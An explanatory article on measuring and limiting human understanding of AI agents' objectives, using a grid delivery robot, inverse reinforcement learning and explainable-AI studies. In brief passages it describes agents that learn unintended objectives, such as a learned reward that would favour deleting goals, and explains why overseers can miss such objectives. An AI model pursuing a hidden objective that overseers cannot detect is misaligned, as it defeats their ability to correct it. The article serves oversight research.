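# How human understanding of an AI agent's objectives declines as tasks grow larger and longer

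## What it means to understand an agent's objective, and how it is measured

An AI agent is a program or robot that works towards a goal through a series of actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Overseers, the people who must judge or correct what the agent does, need some understanding of its objective to do so well. The objective is whatever the agent's behaviour is directed at, which can differ from its instructions. For example, a company may tell a robot to deliver parcels to a desk, but a flaw in training may leave the robot trying to reach something else that happens to be at the same desk.

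Researchers in AI safety and in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems intelligible to people, study how human understanding of an agent's objective weakens as the agent takes on bigger tasks. A task can become harder to oversee for several reasons. Its size may grow, with more situations that can arise and more things that matter in them. Its horizon, the number of steps or the time over which the agent pursues its objective, may lengthen. Its stochasticity, the amount of chance in how the environment responds or in how the agent chooses, may increase. The expertise gap, how much more the agent knows or can do on the task than the overseer, may widen. These causes often occur together, but they call for different remedies. For example, a complete record of a long chemistry task is little help to an overseer who doesn't know enough chemistry to understand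 it.

### A delivery robot on a grid

In a simple example, a robot delivers a parcel on an office floor divided into a five-by-five grid of squares. It starts in the south-west corner, and the recipient's desk is in the south-east corner, four squares away along the south wall. The middle square along that wall is wet. Each move takes the robot one square north, south, east or west, and the run ends when the robot reaches the desk or has made ten moves.

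The robot's state is its situation, which here is just the square it occupies, so its state space (the set of all possible states) has 25 members. Its actions are the four moves. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the record of each square it occupies and each move it makes, in order, during one run.

A reward function gives each situation or action a score. Engineers use reward functions to train agents, and researchers use them to describe what an agent's objective is. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, write the usual form as R(s) = ωᵀΦ(s): list the features of state s, multiply each by a weight, and add up. Let the robot's reward function have three features, with this score for every square it enters:

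R(s) = 10 × desk(s) − 4 × wet(s) − 1 × move(s)

Here desk(s) is 1 on the desk's square and 0 elsewhere, wet(s) is 1 on the wet square and 0 elsewhere, and move(s) is always 1, so every move subtracts a point. The straight route takes four moves and crosses the wet square, so its total is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. A detour through the second row takes six moves and avoids the wet square, so its total is 10 − 6 = 4, the highest possible. There are four such detours, because the robot can leave the wall at either of two squares and return to it at either of two others.

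### Three abilities

A study presented as a test of whether people understand an agent may measure whether they can name its objective, predict its next action, or judge whether its output is correct. Someone who can do one of these may be unable to do the others.

An overseer who has read the robot's three weights fully knows its objective but still cannot predict whether it will move north or east first, since a best route can start with either. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) borrows an illustration of the same point from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict the turns but knows where the car will end up. Michaud, Gleave and Russell expect the complexity of human objectives to stay constant or grow slowly while agents' ways of achieving them become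 much more complex. If they are right, people might still be able to name an agent's objective long after they can no longer predict its moves.

That is an expectation, though, and their own experiments give some reason for caution. They trained a reward function to reproduce the scores of a small grid game in which an agent earns a point by covering a goal square. The learned function returned roughly 0 whenever a goal square was visible anywhere on the map and 1 when none was. Agents trained on this function still did almost exactly as well at the real game as agents trained on the true scores, even on a new map with two goals. An observer would have said that the agent's objective was to reach the goal. But Michaud and colleagues point out that if a map contained an object that deletes all the goals, the learned function would reward going to that object.

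An overseer can also predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its objective. If a charging point is on the same square as the desk, a robot trained to recharge has the same best routes as one trained to deliver, as long as both reward functions penalise water and delay equally. An overseer who has watched fifty runs may know all the robot's habits and still be unable to tell which objective it was trained on. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) scores "action" and "intent" separately when it grades explanations of an agent's behaviour. In its search-and-rescue example, an engineer moves south to get closer to a room full of rubble. An explanation that predicts the move south but says the engineer is heading for a nearby unexplored room gets the action right and the intent wrong.

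An overseer who finds the parcel on the desk can correctly mark the run a success, whichever robot made it. An overseer can also understand the objective but be unable to judge the output. If the parcel is medicine, the overseer may know that the robot's objective is to bring the right bottle but be unable to tell, as a pharmacist could, whether this is the right one.

Experiments with people also find that different measures of understanding can give different results. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), participants watched ten recorded runs of an agent in a grid of rooms. Then, for a new starting position, they either picked out that agent's behaviour or guessed whether it would succeed. With randomly chosen recordings, they picked the right behaviour 4% of the time and guessed success or failure correctly 63% of the time. When the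 researchers chose recordings to show what the agent would do from other states, recognition rose to 36%, but correct guesses about success rose only to 69%. The recognition figures are rough because they come from groups of ten, and random guessing would get half of the success-or-failure questions right. Still, the chosen recordings improved recognition much more than prediction, and neither task tested whether participants could identify the agent's goal.

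Psychologists make a similar distinction when they study how people understand each other. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) gave 60 participants 18 trials of goal inference and 18 of action inference, all about someone building with blocks. In the action trials, participants knew the finished structure and had to judge which hand movements the builder would make; in the goal trials, they had to infer the structure. The model that Shah and colleagues fit to the answers multiplies the probability of a goal by the probability of a plan given that goal. Predicting actions from a known goal requires only the second probability, but inferring a goal from behaviour also requires estimating how likely each goal was beforehand, and an overseer can be badly wrong about that while understanding the mechanics of the task very well.

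### The measures

*Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman's doctoral thesis (2023), proposed four ways to score how closely a person's idea of a reward function matches an agent's, and tested them with participants. A factor analysis, which looks for scores that rise and fall together, found two components. These were feature alignment, which is whether the person has the right features and weights, and policy alignment, which is whether the person's idea of the reward function leads to the same behaviour as the agent's. Sanneman and colleagues then took one measure from each component.

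Feature ranking asks the person to put the features in order of importance. The researcher breaks that order into pairwise comparisons ("the desk matters more than the wet floor") and does the same with the agent's true weights:

FR = (number of comparisons in both sets) ÷ (number of comparisons in either set)

The weights in the robot's reward function have sizes 10 for the desk, 4 for the wet floor and 1 for moves, so the desk matters most and moves matter least. Suppose Ana thinks that saving moves matters more than staying dry. She gets two of the three comparisons right. The denominator counts her three comparisons plus the true one she missed, so she scores 2/4 = 0.5. Ben thinks that staying dry matters more than delivering the parcel. He also gets one comparison wrong, so his score is the same. Ordering three features at random scores 0.4 on average, so both scores are only slightly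 better than chance.

Best demonstration asks the person to carry out the task as the agent ideally would. The researcher scores the attempt with the agent's true reward function and places it on a scale between the best possible run and the worst:

BD = 1 − (best total − person's total) ÷ (best total − worst total)

Ben takes the dry detour, earns 4, and scores a perfect 1. Ana goes straight across the water and earns 2. The worst possible run steps on and off the wet square until the ten moves are up, entering the water five times and earning −10 − 20 = −30. Ana earns 2 less than Ben, and the best and worst runs are 34 apart, so her score is 1 − 2/34, or 0.94. Ana and Ben have equal feature rankings but different demonstration scores, and Ben, despite his perfect demonstration, holds a belief about the robot that would matter a great deal if the only way to the desk were flooded.

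The scale of best demonstration also depends on the length of the task. If the robot has twenty moves instead of ten, the worst total falls to −60, and Ana scores 0.97 for the same mistake. Anyone comparing these scores between short and long tasks has to allow for this, or they may miss a decline in understanding.

Sanneman and colleagues used both measures with people who had to cross a five-by-five grid, and analysed 45 of the 51 completed surveys. Each participant saw heat maps that grouped the squares into one to eight regions, some faithful to the true rewards and some misleading. Both scores fell as the maps became less accurate. The rank correlations with the map's error were −0.97 and −0.83 for feature ranking on the two grids, and −0.63 and −0.68 for best demonstration. In a second task, with rewards attached to colours, feature ranking still followed the accuracy of the explanation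 but best demonstration did not, which the researchers link to the more complicated pictures. Participants read a description of the reward function and did not have to infer it from an agent's behaviour, so the results concern how well people absorb an objective that is explained to them.

Goal identification comes closer to an overseer's situation. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers train several agents in one environment, each with its own reward function. They show a participant an explanation of one agent's decisions and ask which goal on a list that agent is pursuing. The score is the share of correct choices. For the delivery robot, the list might be to deliver the parcel, to recharge, to visit every square, and to stay dry. An overseer who correctly identifies the goals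 of 9 robots out of 20 scores 45%, compared with 25% for guessing. With only two goals on the list, 45% would be slightly worse than guessing. In the paper's test on the video game Ms. Pacman, users who were given explanations of the agent's next action identified its goal at a rate close to chance.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) note in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the test needs a separately trained agent for every goal, though it is easy to score and holds up when the environment varies. A more serious limitation for oversight is that participants choose from a list of possible goals. Real overseers have no such list, and a list can't include an objective that nobody thought of, so goal identification scores probably overstate how well overseers would understand an agent's objective.

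Asking people to predict the agent's next action remains the more common test. Researchers in explainable AI call the general version simulatability, meaning how well a person can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. A prediction takes little effort to check, but Gyevnar and Towers warn that the answer may be easy to guess and that single moves explain little when an agent makes hundreds or thousands of them. They also consider asking for the agent's next sub-goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge. This would suit long tasks better, but researchers have no agreed way to identify an agent's true sub-goal. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), some recent studies replace human participants with language models because human studies are hard to scale, but those models can bypass the explanation they are meant to rely on. Such studies also give no direct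 evidence about human understanding.

Research on overseeing language models has mostly used a different approach. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) sets out an experimental design called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more about the task than they do. Experts, who know more than the model, only check the result at the end.

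*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for their own answers to a question and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The method relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that judges could reach correct answers to questions beyond their own competence.

Both designs measure whether people can judge an output. Bowman and colleagues scored their participants on multiple-choice questions with known answers and did not ask them what the model was pursuing. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise measures how often the judge picks the right answer. The debaters' objective is clear in that experiment, since each one argues to win whichever side the researchers assign it, and that side is correct exactly half the time.

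### What makes a task complex

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes four dimensions of domain complexity for comparing explanations across tasks. Reward complexity is the complexity of the reward function as a whole, which Sanneman's thesis measures by the number of features. It would increase for an office delivery robot if noise, battery wear and the recipient's lunch hour were also given weights. Feature complexity is the complexity of the individual features. For example, "in somebody's way" needs more explanation than "wet". Environment complexity is the complexity of the world the agent acts in, and would increase if the office had forty floors. Situational complexity depends on the circumstances in which a person has to understand the agent, such as while answering the phone and watching two other robots.

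The reward, feature and environment axes describe different aspects of a task's size. Separating them is useful because a large building with one simple rule may be easier to follow than a single room with twelve. Situational complexity describes the load on the overseer, which can make any task harder. Horizon, stochasticity and the expertise gap have no axis of their own. Sanneman's later experiments varied the number of reward features, agents and simultaneous tasks, so this line of work, which measures people's knowledge of objectives more directly than most, has tested size and workload. Evidence on the other causes has to come from studies designed for other purposes. For the expertise gap, these are largely sandwiching and debate experiments, which score whether answers are correct.

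## What a perfect observer could infer from behaviour alone

An overseer may misread an agent's objective because they missed something in its behaviour, or because the behaviour didn't contain enough information to identify the objective. Imagining an ideal observer, who draws every valid inference from the available evidence, helps to tell these cases apart. If the ideal observer can't work out the agent's objective from its behaviour alone, no overseer can either.

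### Working backwards from actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe how such an observer would reason. An agent that plans starts with a goal and works out which actions lead to it. The observer starts with the actions and works back to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

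The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent did anything. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted this way. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If a goal has a prior of zero, its probability stays at zero whatever the agent does.

The observer can infer the agent's goal one action at a time. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Tan and colleagues (2023) give each possible goal a weight, multiply it by the probability of each new action under that goal, and rescale the weights to sum to one.

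To get those probabilities, the observer needs a model of how agents choose. A perfectly rational agent would never step away from its goal, so under that model a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. Researchers therefore usually assume a noisily rational agent, which makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often than cheap ones:

P(a | s, goal) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × Q) over all the available actions)

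Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values it almost always picks the best action.

Suppose the delivery robot is in the middle of a long corridor. Goal A is to reach the recipient's desk at the east end, and goal B is to reach the charging point at the west end. The robot can only move east or west, and it loses one point for each move. A move in the wrong direction is worth two points less than a move in the right direction, because the robot wastes that move and another coming back. If β is 0.69, then exp(0.69 × 2) is about 4, so the robot is four times as likely to go the right way as the wrong way. It therefore moves east with probability 0.8 under goal A and 0.2 under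 goal B.

### How much each step reveals

An observer who starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely will be 80% sure of the desk after one eastward move, 94% sure after two and 98% sure after three. A westward move cancels an eastward one, so after two moves east and one west the observer is 80% sure.

Logarithms make it possible to add evidence up instead of multiplying it. An eastward move is four times as likely under goal A as under goal B, so it provides ln 4 = 1.39 nats of evidence for A (a nat is the unit of evidence when the logarithms are natural ones). A westward move provides 1.39 nats against A. If the robot is in fact heading for the desk, each step provides on average

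0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83 nats

in favour of the truth. A more erratic robot would provide less.

To be 99% sure, the observer needs to see four more eastward moves than westward ones, because a lead of three gives odds of only 64 to 1. The lead grows by 0.6 per step on average, so this takes 6.7 steps. If the west end has 16 possible destinations instead of one, and all 17 places are equally likely beforehand, the observer needs a lead of six, which takes ten steps on average. With 1,024 destinations at the west end it takes 15 steps, and with about a million it takes 23. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate goals, so quadrupling the number of rival goals adds fewer than two steps.

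This calculation assumes that every eastward step is evidence against all the rival destinations at once. If the robot were heading west, an observer would quickly rule out the desk but could not tell the western destinations apart from its movement along the corridor. To identify one of many scattered rooms, the observer needs to see the robot make choices that separate them. If each turning halves the remaining rooms and the robot never errs, ten turnings are enough for 1,024 rooms and twenty for a million, so the number of turnings needed still grows logarithmically with the number of rooms.

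An observer learns nothing about which of two goals an agent has from steps that serve both equally well. If the desk and the charging point were both at the east end, the ratio of the two probabilities would be 1 at every step, so its logarithm would be 0.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people respond to evidence in this way. They showed 16 participants short animations of an agent moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals, and paused each animation to ask how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the agent had to go round a wall to reach either goal A or goal B. Participants rated A and B about equally likely until the agent had passed the wall, and the next step or two made the goal clear. When the researchers put a gap in the wall, an agent heading for B could take a short cut, so going round the wall was evidence against B. Participants now rated B less likely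 while the agent was still on its way round. The evidence in a step therefore depends on what else the agent could have done, and an overseer who doesn't know about the gap will miss the evidence against B.

Some researchers measure an environment's worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of steps an agent can take there before revealing its goal. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, trained a neural network to predict this number from an environment's layout, then searched for small changes that would lower it, such as blocking a square or moving an object in a simulated kitchen. In their experiments with people, the redesigned layouts made it easier to recognise a person's goal.

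In simple settings, people's judgements are close to those of the ideal observer. The best model in the maze experiment correlated at 0.97 with participants' average ratings. Ying and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 in an experiment where 120 participants watched a person and a robot cooperate to fetch one of four gems. The half who also read the person's instruction to the robot, such as a request to unlock the blue door, became sure of the goal sooner. Both experiments measured people's beliefs about a goal, not their ability to judge whether a task had been done well.

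A much cruder rule, which considers only the agent's latest move, did almost as well in the maze, with a correlation of 0.96, so the high correlations are less impressive than they look. The rule failed when the latest move fitted both goals A and B but the earlier path favoured A. In those cases, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, so they were remembering and using earlier moves. But the paths were less than twenty moves long and stayed on the screen as a trail, so the results don't show how well people would combine evidence over hundreds of steps.

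### Why more behaviour should not make an observer worse

An ideal observer can always ignore a new step, so seeing more behaviour cannot make its inferences worse on average. In the corridor with two destinations, it gives the true goal an average probability of 0.5 at the start, 0.68 after one step, 0.76 after two and 0.83 after three. Individual steps can still mislead it, as one in five does in this example.

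The guarantee also depends on the observer having the right model of the agent. Suppose the robot is heading for a lift beside the desk, but the observer doesn't know the lift is there. Every step will make the observer more confident that the robot wants the desk. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to predict what simulated agents would do next. Each network came close to the best possible predictions for the kind of agent in its training data, but it carried over the expectations it had learned when tested on another kind. That experiment measured prediction of actions, but wrong expectations can distort inferences about goals in the same way.

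If people understand an agent less well when its tasks are longer, the cause is something other than the extra behaviour itself. People may not have enough attention to follow it all, and someone who reads 50 steps out of 5,000 gets no benefit from the rest. The record may leave out steps that mattered. The candidate goals may lead to different actions only late in the task, so an overseer who checks halfway through has seen only steps that serve all of them. The agent's objective may also change during the task.

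Baker and colleagues modelled changing objectives by giving the agent a fixed probability of switching goals after each action. This improved the match with people's judgements, especially when participants saw a whole path and had to say what the agent had been aiming for at an earlier point. The switching model had a correlation of 0.95 with their answers, compared with 0.57 for the single-goal model. If goals can change, old evidence becomes less useful for inferring the current goal. If the robot in the corridor has a one-in-ten chance of swapping destinations after every move, the ideal observer can be no more than about 96% sure that it is currently heading for the desk, even after it has moved east a thousand times in a row.

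### Objectives that behaviour cannot separate

The observer in the corridor had a list of destinations to choose from. Without a list, an observer has to infer the reward function itself, a problem computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derives the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always has more than one member. For example, a reward function that gives zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour (*Learning from humans*, The Gradient).

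In the five-by-five office, the detour round the wet square adds two moves and loses the robot 2 points. A perfectly rational robot will take that detour whenever the penalty for water is more than 2 points, so an observer who watches it go round a thousand times still can't tell a penalty of 3 from a penalty of 3,000. Doubling all the weights also leaves the behaviour unchanged. If the robot sometimes errs, its mistakes give some indication of how much is at stake, but a robot with doubled rewards and half the rationality parameter would behave identically.

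Another way to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour is potential shaping. It adds a term that depends on where the agent is coming from and where it is going:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount rate, which reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose there is no discounting and the robot gains 3 points whenever it enters the square with the coffee machine and loses 3 points whenever it leaves. The gains and losses cancel out over any run that ends at the desk, so the robot's best routes are the same as before, even though someone reading the reward function might conclude that its goal was to get coffee.

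Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that such ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. They also explain that it is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the observer's question. An overseer who only wants to predict the robot's route in the same office can ignore the difference between penalties of 3 and 3,000. But if a flood covered every route to the desk, whether the robot delivered the parcel would depend on the size of the penalty.

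Varied environments can reduce this ambiguity. Suppose the observer watches the robot in offices where avoiding one wet square takes two, four, six or eight extra moves. If the robot accepts six extra moves but not eight, the penalty for a wet square must be between six and eight times the penalty for a move. In theory, an observer who saw optimal behaviour in every possible environment could work out the agent's rewards, except for details that don't affect its preferences, such as the scale of the rewards.

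Assumptions about the reward function can narrow the set too. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), van der Laan and colleagues have shown that behaviour identifies the reward function exactly if the observer knows of a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. But assumptions can also make the inference fragile. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli give examples in which the observer assumes that rewards depend only on the state, or that they stay the same over time. In these examples, a tiny error in the observer's estimate of how the environment responds can greatly change the inferred set of reward functions.

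If the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, behaviour alone can't identify its reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that same policy. The behaviour of the robot that delivers parcels fits a reward function that favours delivery and a planner that pursues it well. It fits equally well with a reward function that penalises delivery and a planner that always picks the worst available action. Observing the robot in varied environments doesn't help, because both combinations lead to the same actions everywhere.

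Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not reveal its objectives. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite requires only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy, paired with a reward of zero everywhere.

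They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent's rationality or its rewards that observation can't supply. They were writing about machines that infer human preferences, and they note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. The argument also applies to people who watch machines, although overseers of an AI agent have some additional evidence. If engineers trained the agent to increase a score and it got better at doing so, it's hard to believe that its planner always picks the worst action. But overseers can know how the engineers trained the agent and still not know what it learned to pursue, as the grid game with the misleading reward function showed.

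### How many observations are enough

Even when behaviour narrows down the reward function, an observer may need to see a lot of behaviour. The logarithm in the corridor calculation is small only if the list of possible goals is short. If each of the 25 squares in the office could be good, bad or neutral for the robot, there would be about 850 billion possible reward functions. The logarithm of the number of reward functions grows in proportion to the number of squares, so even an ideal observer needs more evidence in a larger office.

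Sample-complexity bounds state how many observations a method needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) shows that on the order of n² log(nk) samples are sufficient to recover a suitable reward function for n states and k actions. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves that at least on the order of n log n samples are necessary.

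Metelli and colleagues set the harder task of estimating every reward function compatible with the agent's policy. For S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps, they proved that the number of samples needed is of the order of

(H³SA ÷ ε²) × (S + log(1/δ))

where ε is the error allowed and δ is the probability of exceeding it. If the environment responds in the same way at every time step, H² replaces H³. They also gave a method that matches the bound apart from logarithmic factors. When the S inside the brackets dominates, doubling the number of states quadruples the samples needed, and doubling the number of actions doubles them. Doubling the horizon multiplies them by four or eight.

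For each of these samples, the learner chooses any state, action and time step and sees what happens next, rather than watching the agent run as an overseer would. In the main result, the learner already knows the agent's policy, so it needs the samples to find out how the environment works.

Later work shows that much of the data is needed only to recover the complete set of reward functions consistent with the agent's behaviour. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves that if the policy is unknown, recovering this set requires a number of behaviour samples that grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even when known features determine both the rewards and the environment's responses. The paper then considers the easier task of measuring how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best possible under a proposed reward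 function. With the same kind of features, the number of demonstrations needed for this task depends on the number of features and the horizon, but not on the number of states. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) develops this measure into a general framework.

Testing a proposed objective is easier, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. In an example from the 2024 paper, a person likes muffins slightly more than cake, hates vegetable soup, and always eats the muffin. One proposed reward function puts cake slightly ahead of muffins and soup far behind. Another puts soup slightly ahead of muffins and cake far behind. Under both, eating the muffin falls 0.01 short of the best choice, although only the first is close to the person's true preferences. The test can't distinguish them because always eating the muffin doesn't show how cake compares with soup.

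The dependence on the horizon is not inevitable either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies noisily rational agents whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. In an environment without chance, and with a correct model of the agent, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of recorded runs. Twice as many features therefore require about twice as many runs, but in favourable cases the number of runs needed does not grow with their length. The result assumes that the weights can be determined from behaviour. It also counts an error in a weight according to how much that weight affects behaviour, so an observer could have a low overall error and still be badly wrong about something that rarely comes up, such as water on the floor of a dry office.

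These results don't predict how well people will perform. An overseer who already knows how corridors and lifts work doesn't need samples to learn it, and one who only has to decide between delivery and recharging faces the much easier corridor problem. The H³ in the bound describes the hardest problems of a given size, and most tasks are probably easier, so it is no reason to expect people's understanding to fall eightfold when a task doubles in length.

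The lower bounds hold for every method of inference, including human judgement. On the hardest problems, no observer can guarantee the required accuracy with fewer samples than the bound unless they know more about the agent or its environment. People who recognise a goal after a few steps are relying on what they already expect agents to want.

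## Larger tasks: more states, more features, more possible goals

A task can grow by adding states, features in the reward function, or plausible goals for the agent. An ideal observer handles all three by gathering more evidence. People also have to keep that evidence in mind, and they usually see only a small part of what an agent does.

The number of states can grow very quickly even if the reward function keeps the same three weights. If the delivery robot's office has doors that may be open or shut, each extra door doubles the number of states. Seven yes-or-no facts like these give 128 states, and twenty give about a million.

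Extra features make the objective itself longer. Ranking three features by importance requires getting three pairwise comparisons right, while ranking twelve requires 66. A ranking also leaves out how features combine. An overseer may know that the robot's objective gives delivery more weight than staying dry, staying quiet or keeping doorways clear, and still not know whether delivery outweighs all three together.

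The list of possible goals can grow even if each goal is simple. A robot that can take any of 20 objects to any of 20 rooms has 400 possible goals. An ideal observer needs only slightly more evidence as this list grows, but it has to update all 400 probabilities after each step. A person is more likely to track the few goals that seem most probable, which in effect gives every other goal a prior of zero.

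### Memory, sampling and extrapolation

People can hold only a few things in working memory at once. In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) propose that people learning to pursue an unfamiliar goal rely on working memory at first. With consistent practice, they form a "compressed" reward function, a simplified rule that defines the goal, and move it to long-term memory. The theory concerns people's own goals, but if overseers compress an agent's goals in a similar way, twelve features that all follow from "don't disturb anyone" should be easier to remember than five unrelated ones.

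Overseers also have to judge an agent from a sample of states. A larger state space makes that sample less informative only if the states that would reveal a problem become a smaller share of the total. Suppose an overseer sees the robot's moves on ten random squares, and the robot would act differently from a correctly trained one on just one square. The overseer has a 40% chance of catching the difference in an office of 25 squares, and a 0.1% chance in an office of 10,000. If the robot would instead act differently on one square in every hundred, the chance is about 10% whether the office has a thousand squares or a million.

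The overseer has to extrapolate to all the other states. If the only wet square in the office also has a yellow warning sign, someone who watches the robot go around it can't tell whether the robot is avoiding the water or the sign. Their predictions will be right in that office but may be wrong in a building where cleaners leave signs on dry floors.

### Experiments on the number of features

Sanneman and Shah tested the effect of extra features directly in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They explained reward functions with different numbers of features to people in various ways. They then used several tests to measure how well people understood the rewards, not how well they could judge an agent's output.

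Reward functions with more features led to higher workload and lower understanding. Telling people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, although full or nearly full information also raised their workload. Abstraction, which groups related features, was the next best approach. For example, an abstraction might combine penalties for noise, blocked doorways and near-collisions into one penalty for disturbing people. In the most complex settings, people who received abstractions also reported lower workload and rated the explanations more favourably.

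The researchers explained the rewards to participants, so the drop in understanding can't be due only to the difficulty of inferring an objective from behaviour. People also found longer objectives harder to take in. Direct explanations succeeded, but that result applies only when someone has a correct account of the objective to give.

Sanneman also varied the number of agents in her thesis experiments. Adding agents greatly increases the number of states. Two robots on a 25-square floor, for example, have 625 possible pairs of positions. But participants rated scenarios with more agents more positively, and she suggests that simple, separate plans for many agents may be easier to interpret than complicated plans for a few. These ratings were subjective, and people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Still, the ratings are some evidence that a task with more states can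 seem simpler to its overseers if they can consider its parts one at a time.

### The trade-off between accuracy and workload

Grouping features makes an explanation shorter but usually less accurate. Sanneman and colleagues used the information bottleneck, a method from information theory, to describe this trade-off in their heat-map experiments. The method looks for the grouping that maximises

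I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

In the grid task, X is a square, Y is its reward, and Z is the region of the heat map that contains it. I(Y; Z) is the number of bits that the regions give about the rewards. I(X; Z) is the number of bits they give about the identity of the square, which measures the explanation's complexity. β sets how heavily complexity counts against an explanation. A high β produces a map with a few broad regions, and a low β produces a detailed one.

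To measure how inaccurate a map is, the researchers used distortion, which is the average squared error when someone predicts each square's reward from its region. In the delivery robot's office, entering the desk's square is worth 9 points, entering the wet square −5, and entering any of the other 23 squares −1. Four possible maps of these rewards have the following complexity and distortion, if all squares count equally:

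| Regions on the map | Complexity (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One region for the whole office | 0 | 4.58 |
| The desk; everything else | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| The desk; the wet square; everything else | 0.48 | 0 |
| Five north–south strips | 2.32 | 3.71 |

The map with three regions describes the rewards perfectly. The strips are almost five times as complex and much less accurate, because they divide the office in a way that has little to do with the rewards. If every square had a different reward, a perfect map would need 25 regions and 4.64 bits, so a person would have much more to learn even though the number of states would be the same.

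Sanneman and colleagues included maps like the strips so they could vary complexity and distortion separately. They made 15 maps for each reward function, using three ways of grouping the squares at five levels of complexity each. On one grid, the rewards fell steadily with distance from the best square, and on the other they were random. Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with six questions on topics such as effort and frustration.

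Feature-ranking scores followed distortion closely on both grids. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, with a correlation of 0.53 on the random grid and 0.23 on the smooth grid, and the latter could easily be due to chance. In the colour task, which 47 people completed, the correlations between feature ranking and distortion were −0.47 and −0.40. The correlations between complexity and workload were only 0.24 and 0.18, and neither was statistically significant.

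The results were clearer when the analysis combined the two reward functions in each task and allowed for differences between participants. Workload then rose with the complexity of the explanation in both tasks. In the navigation task, it started at about 80 points and rose by 33.5 for each unit of complexity. In the colour task, it started at about 156. This gap is larger than the effect of two units of complexity, so something other than complexity made the colour task much more demanding. Sanneman and colleagues point out that participants in the colour task had to read a heat map of colours and then apply it to a separate grid, whereas in the navigation task the map covered the grid itself.

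The feature-ranking scores were low even for accurate explanations. The line fitted to the grid results predicts a score of only 0.35 out of 1 when distortion is zero. The scores are therefore good evidence that less accurate explanations led to worse understanding, but weaker evidence that people understood the accurate ones well.

A designer could use these relationships to choose an explanation by setting an acceptable workload, finding the corresponding complexity, and picking the map with the least distortion at that level. This requires knowing the true reward function, and the exact method of generating maps becomes much slower as the grid grows. Also, because distortion is averaged over states, it can be low in a large task even when the map would not help people understand the objective. If the office had 10,000 squares but still only one desk and one wet square, a map with a single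 region would have a distortion of just 0.01, but an overseer could not use it to work out where the robot was going.

### Agents that play games

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, found that explanations can overload people even when a task has very few states. They built a simple strategy game because existing ones were too complicated and fast for a controlled experiment. The 124 participants saw all 14 states in which the agent made a decision.

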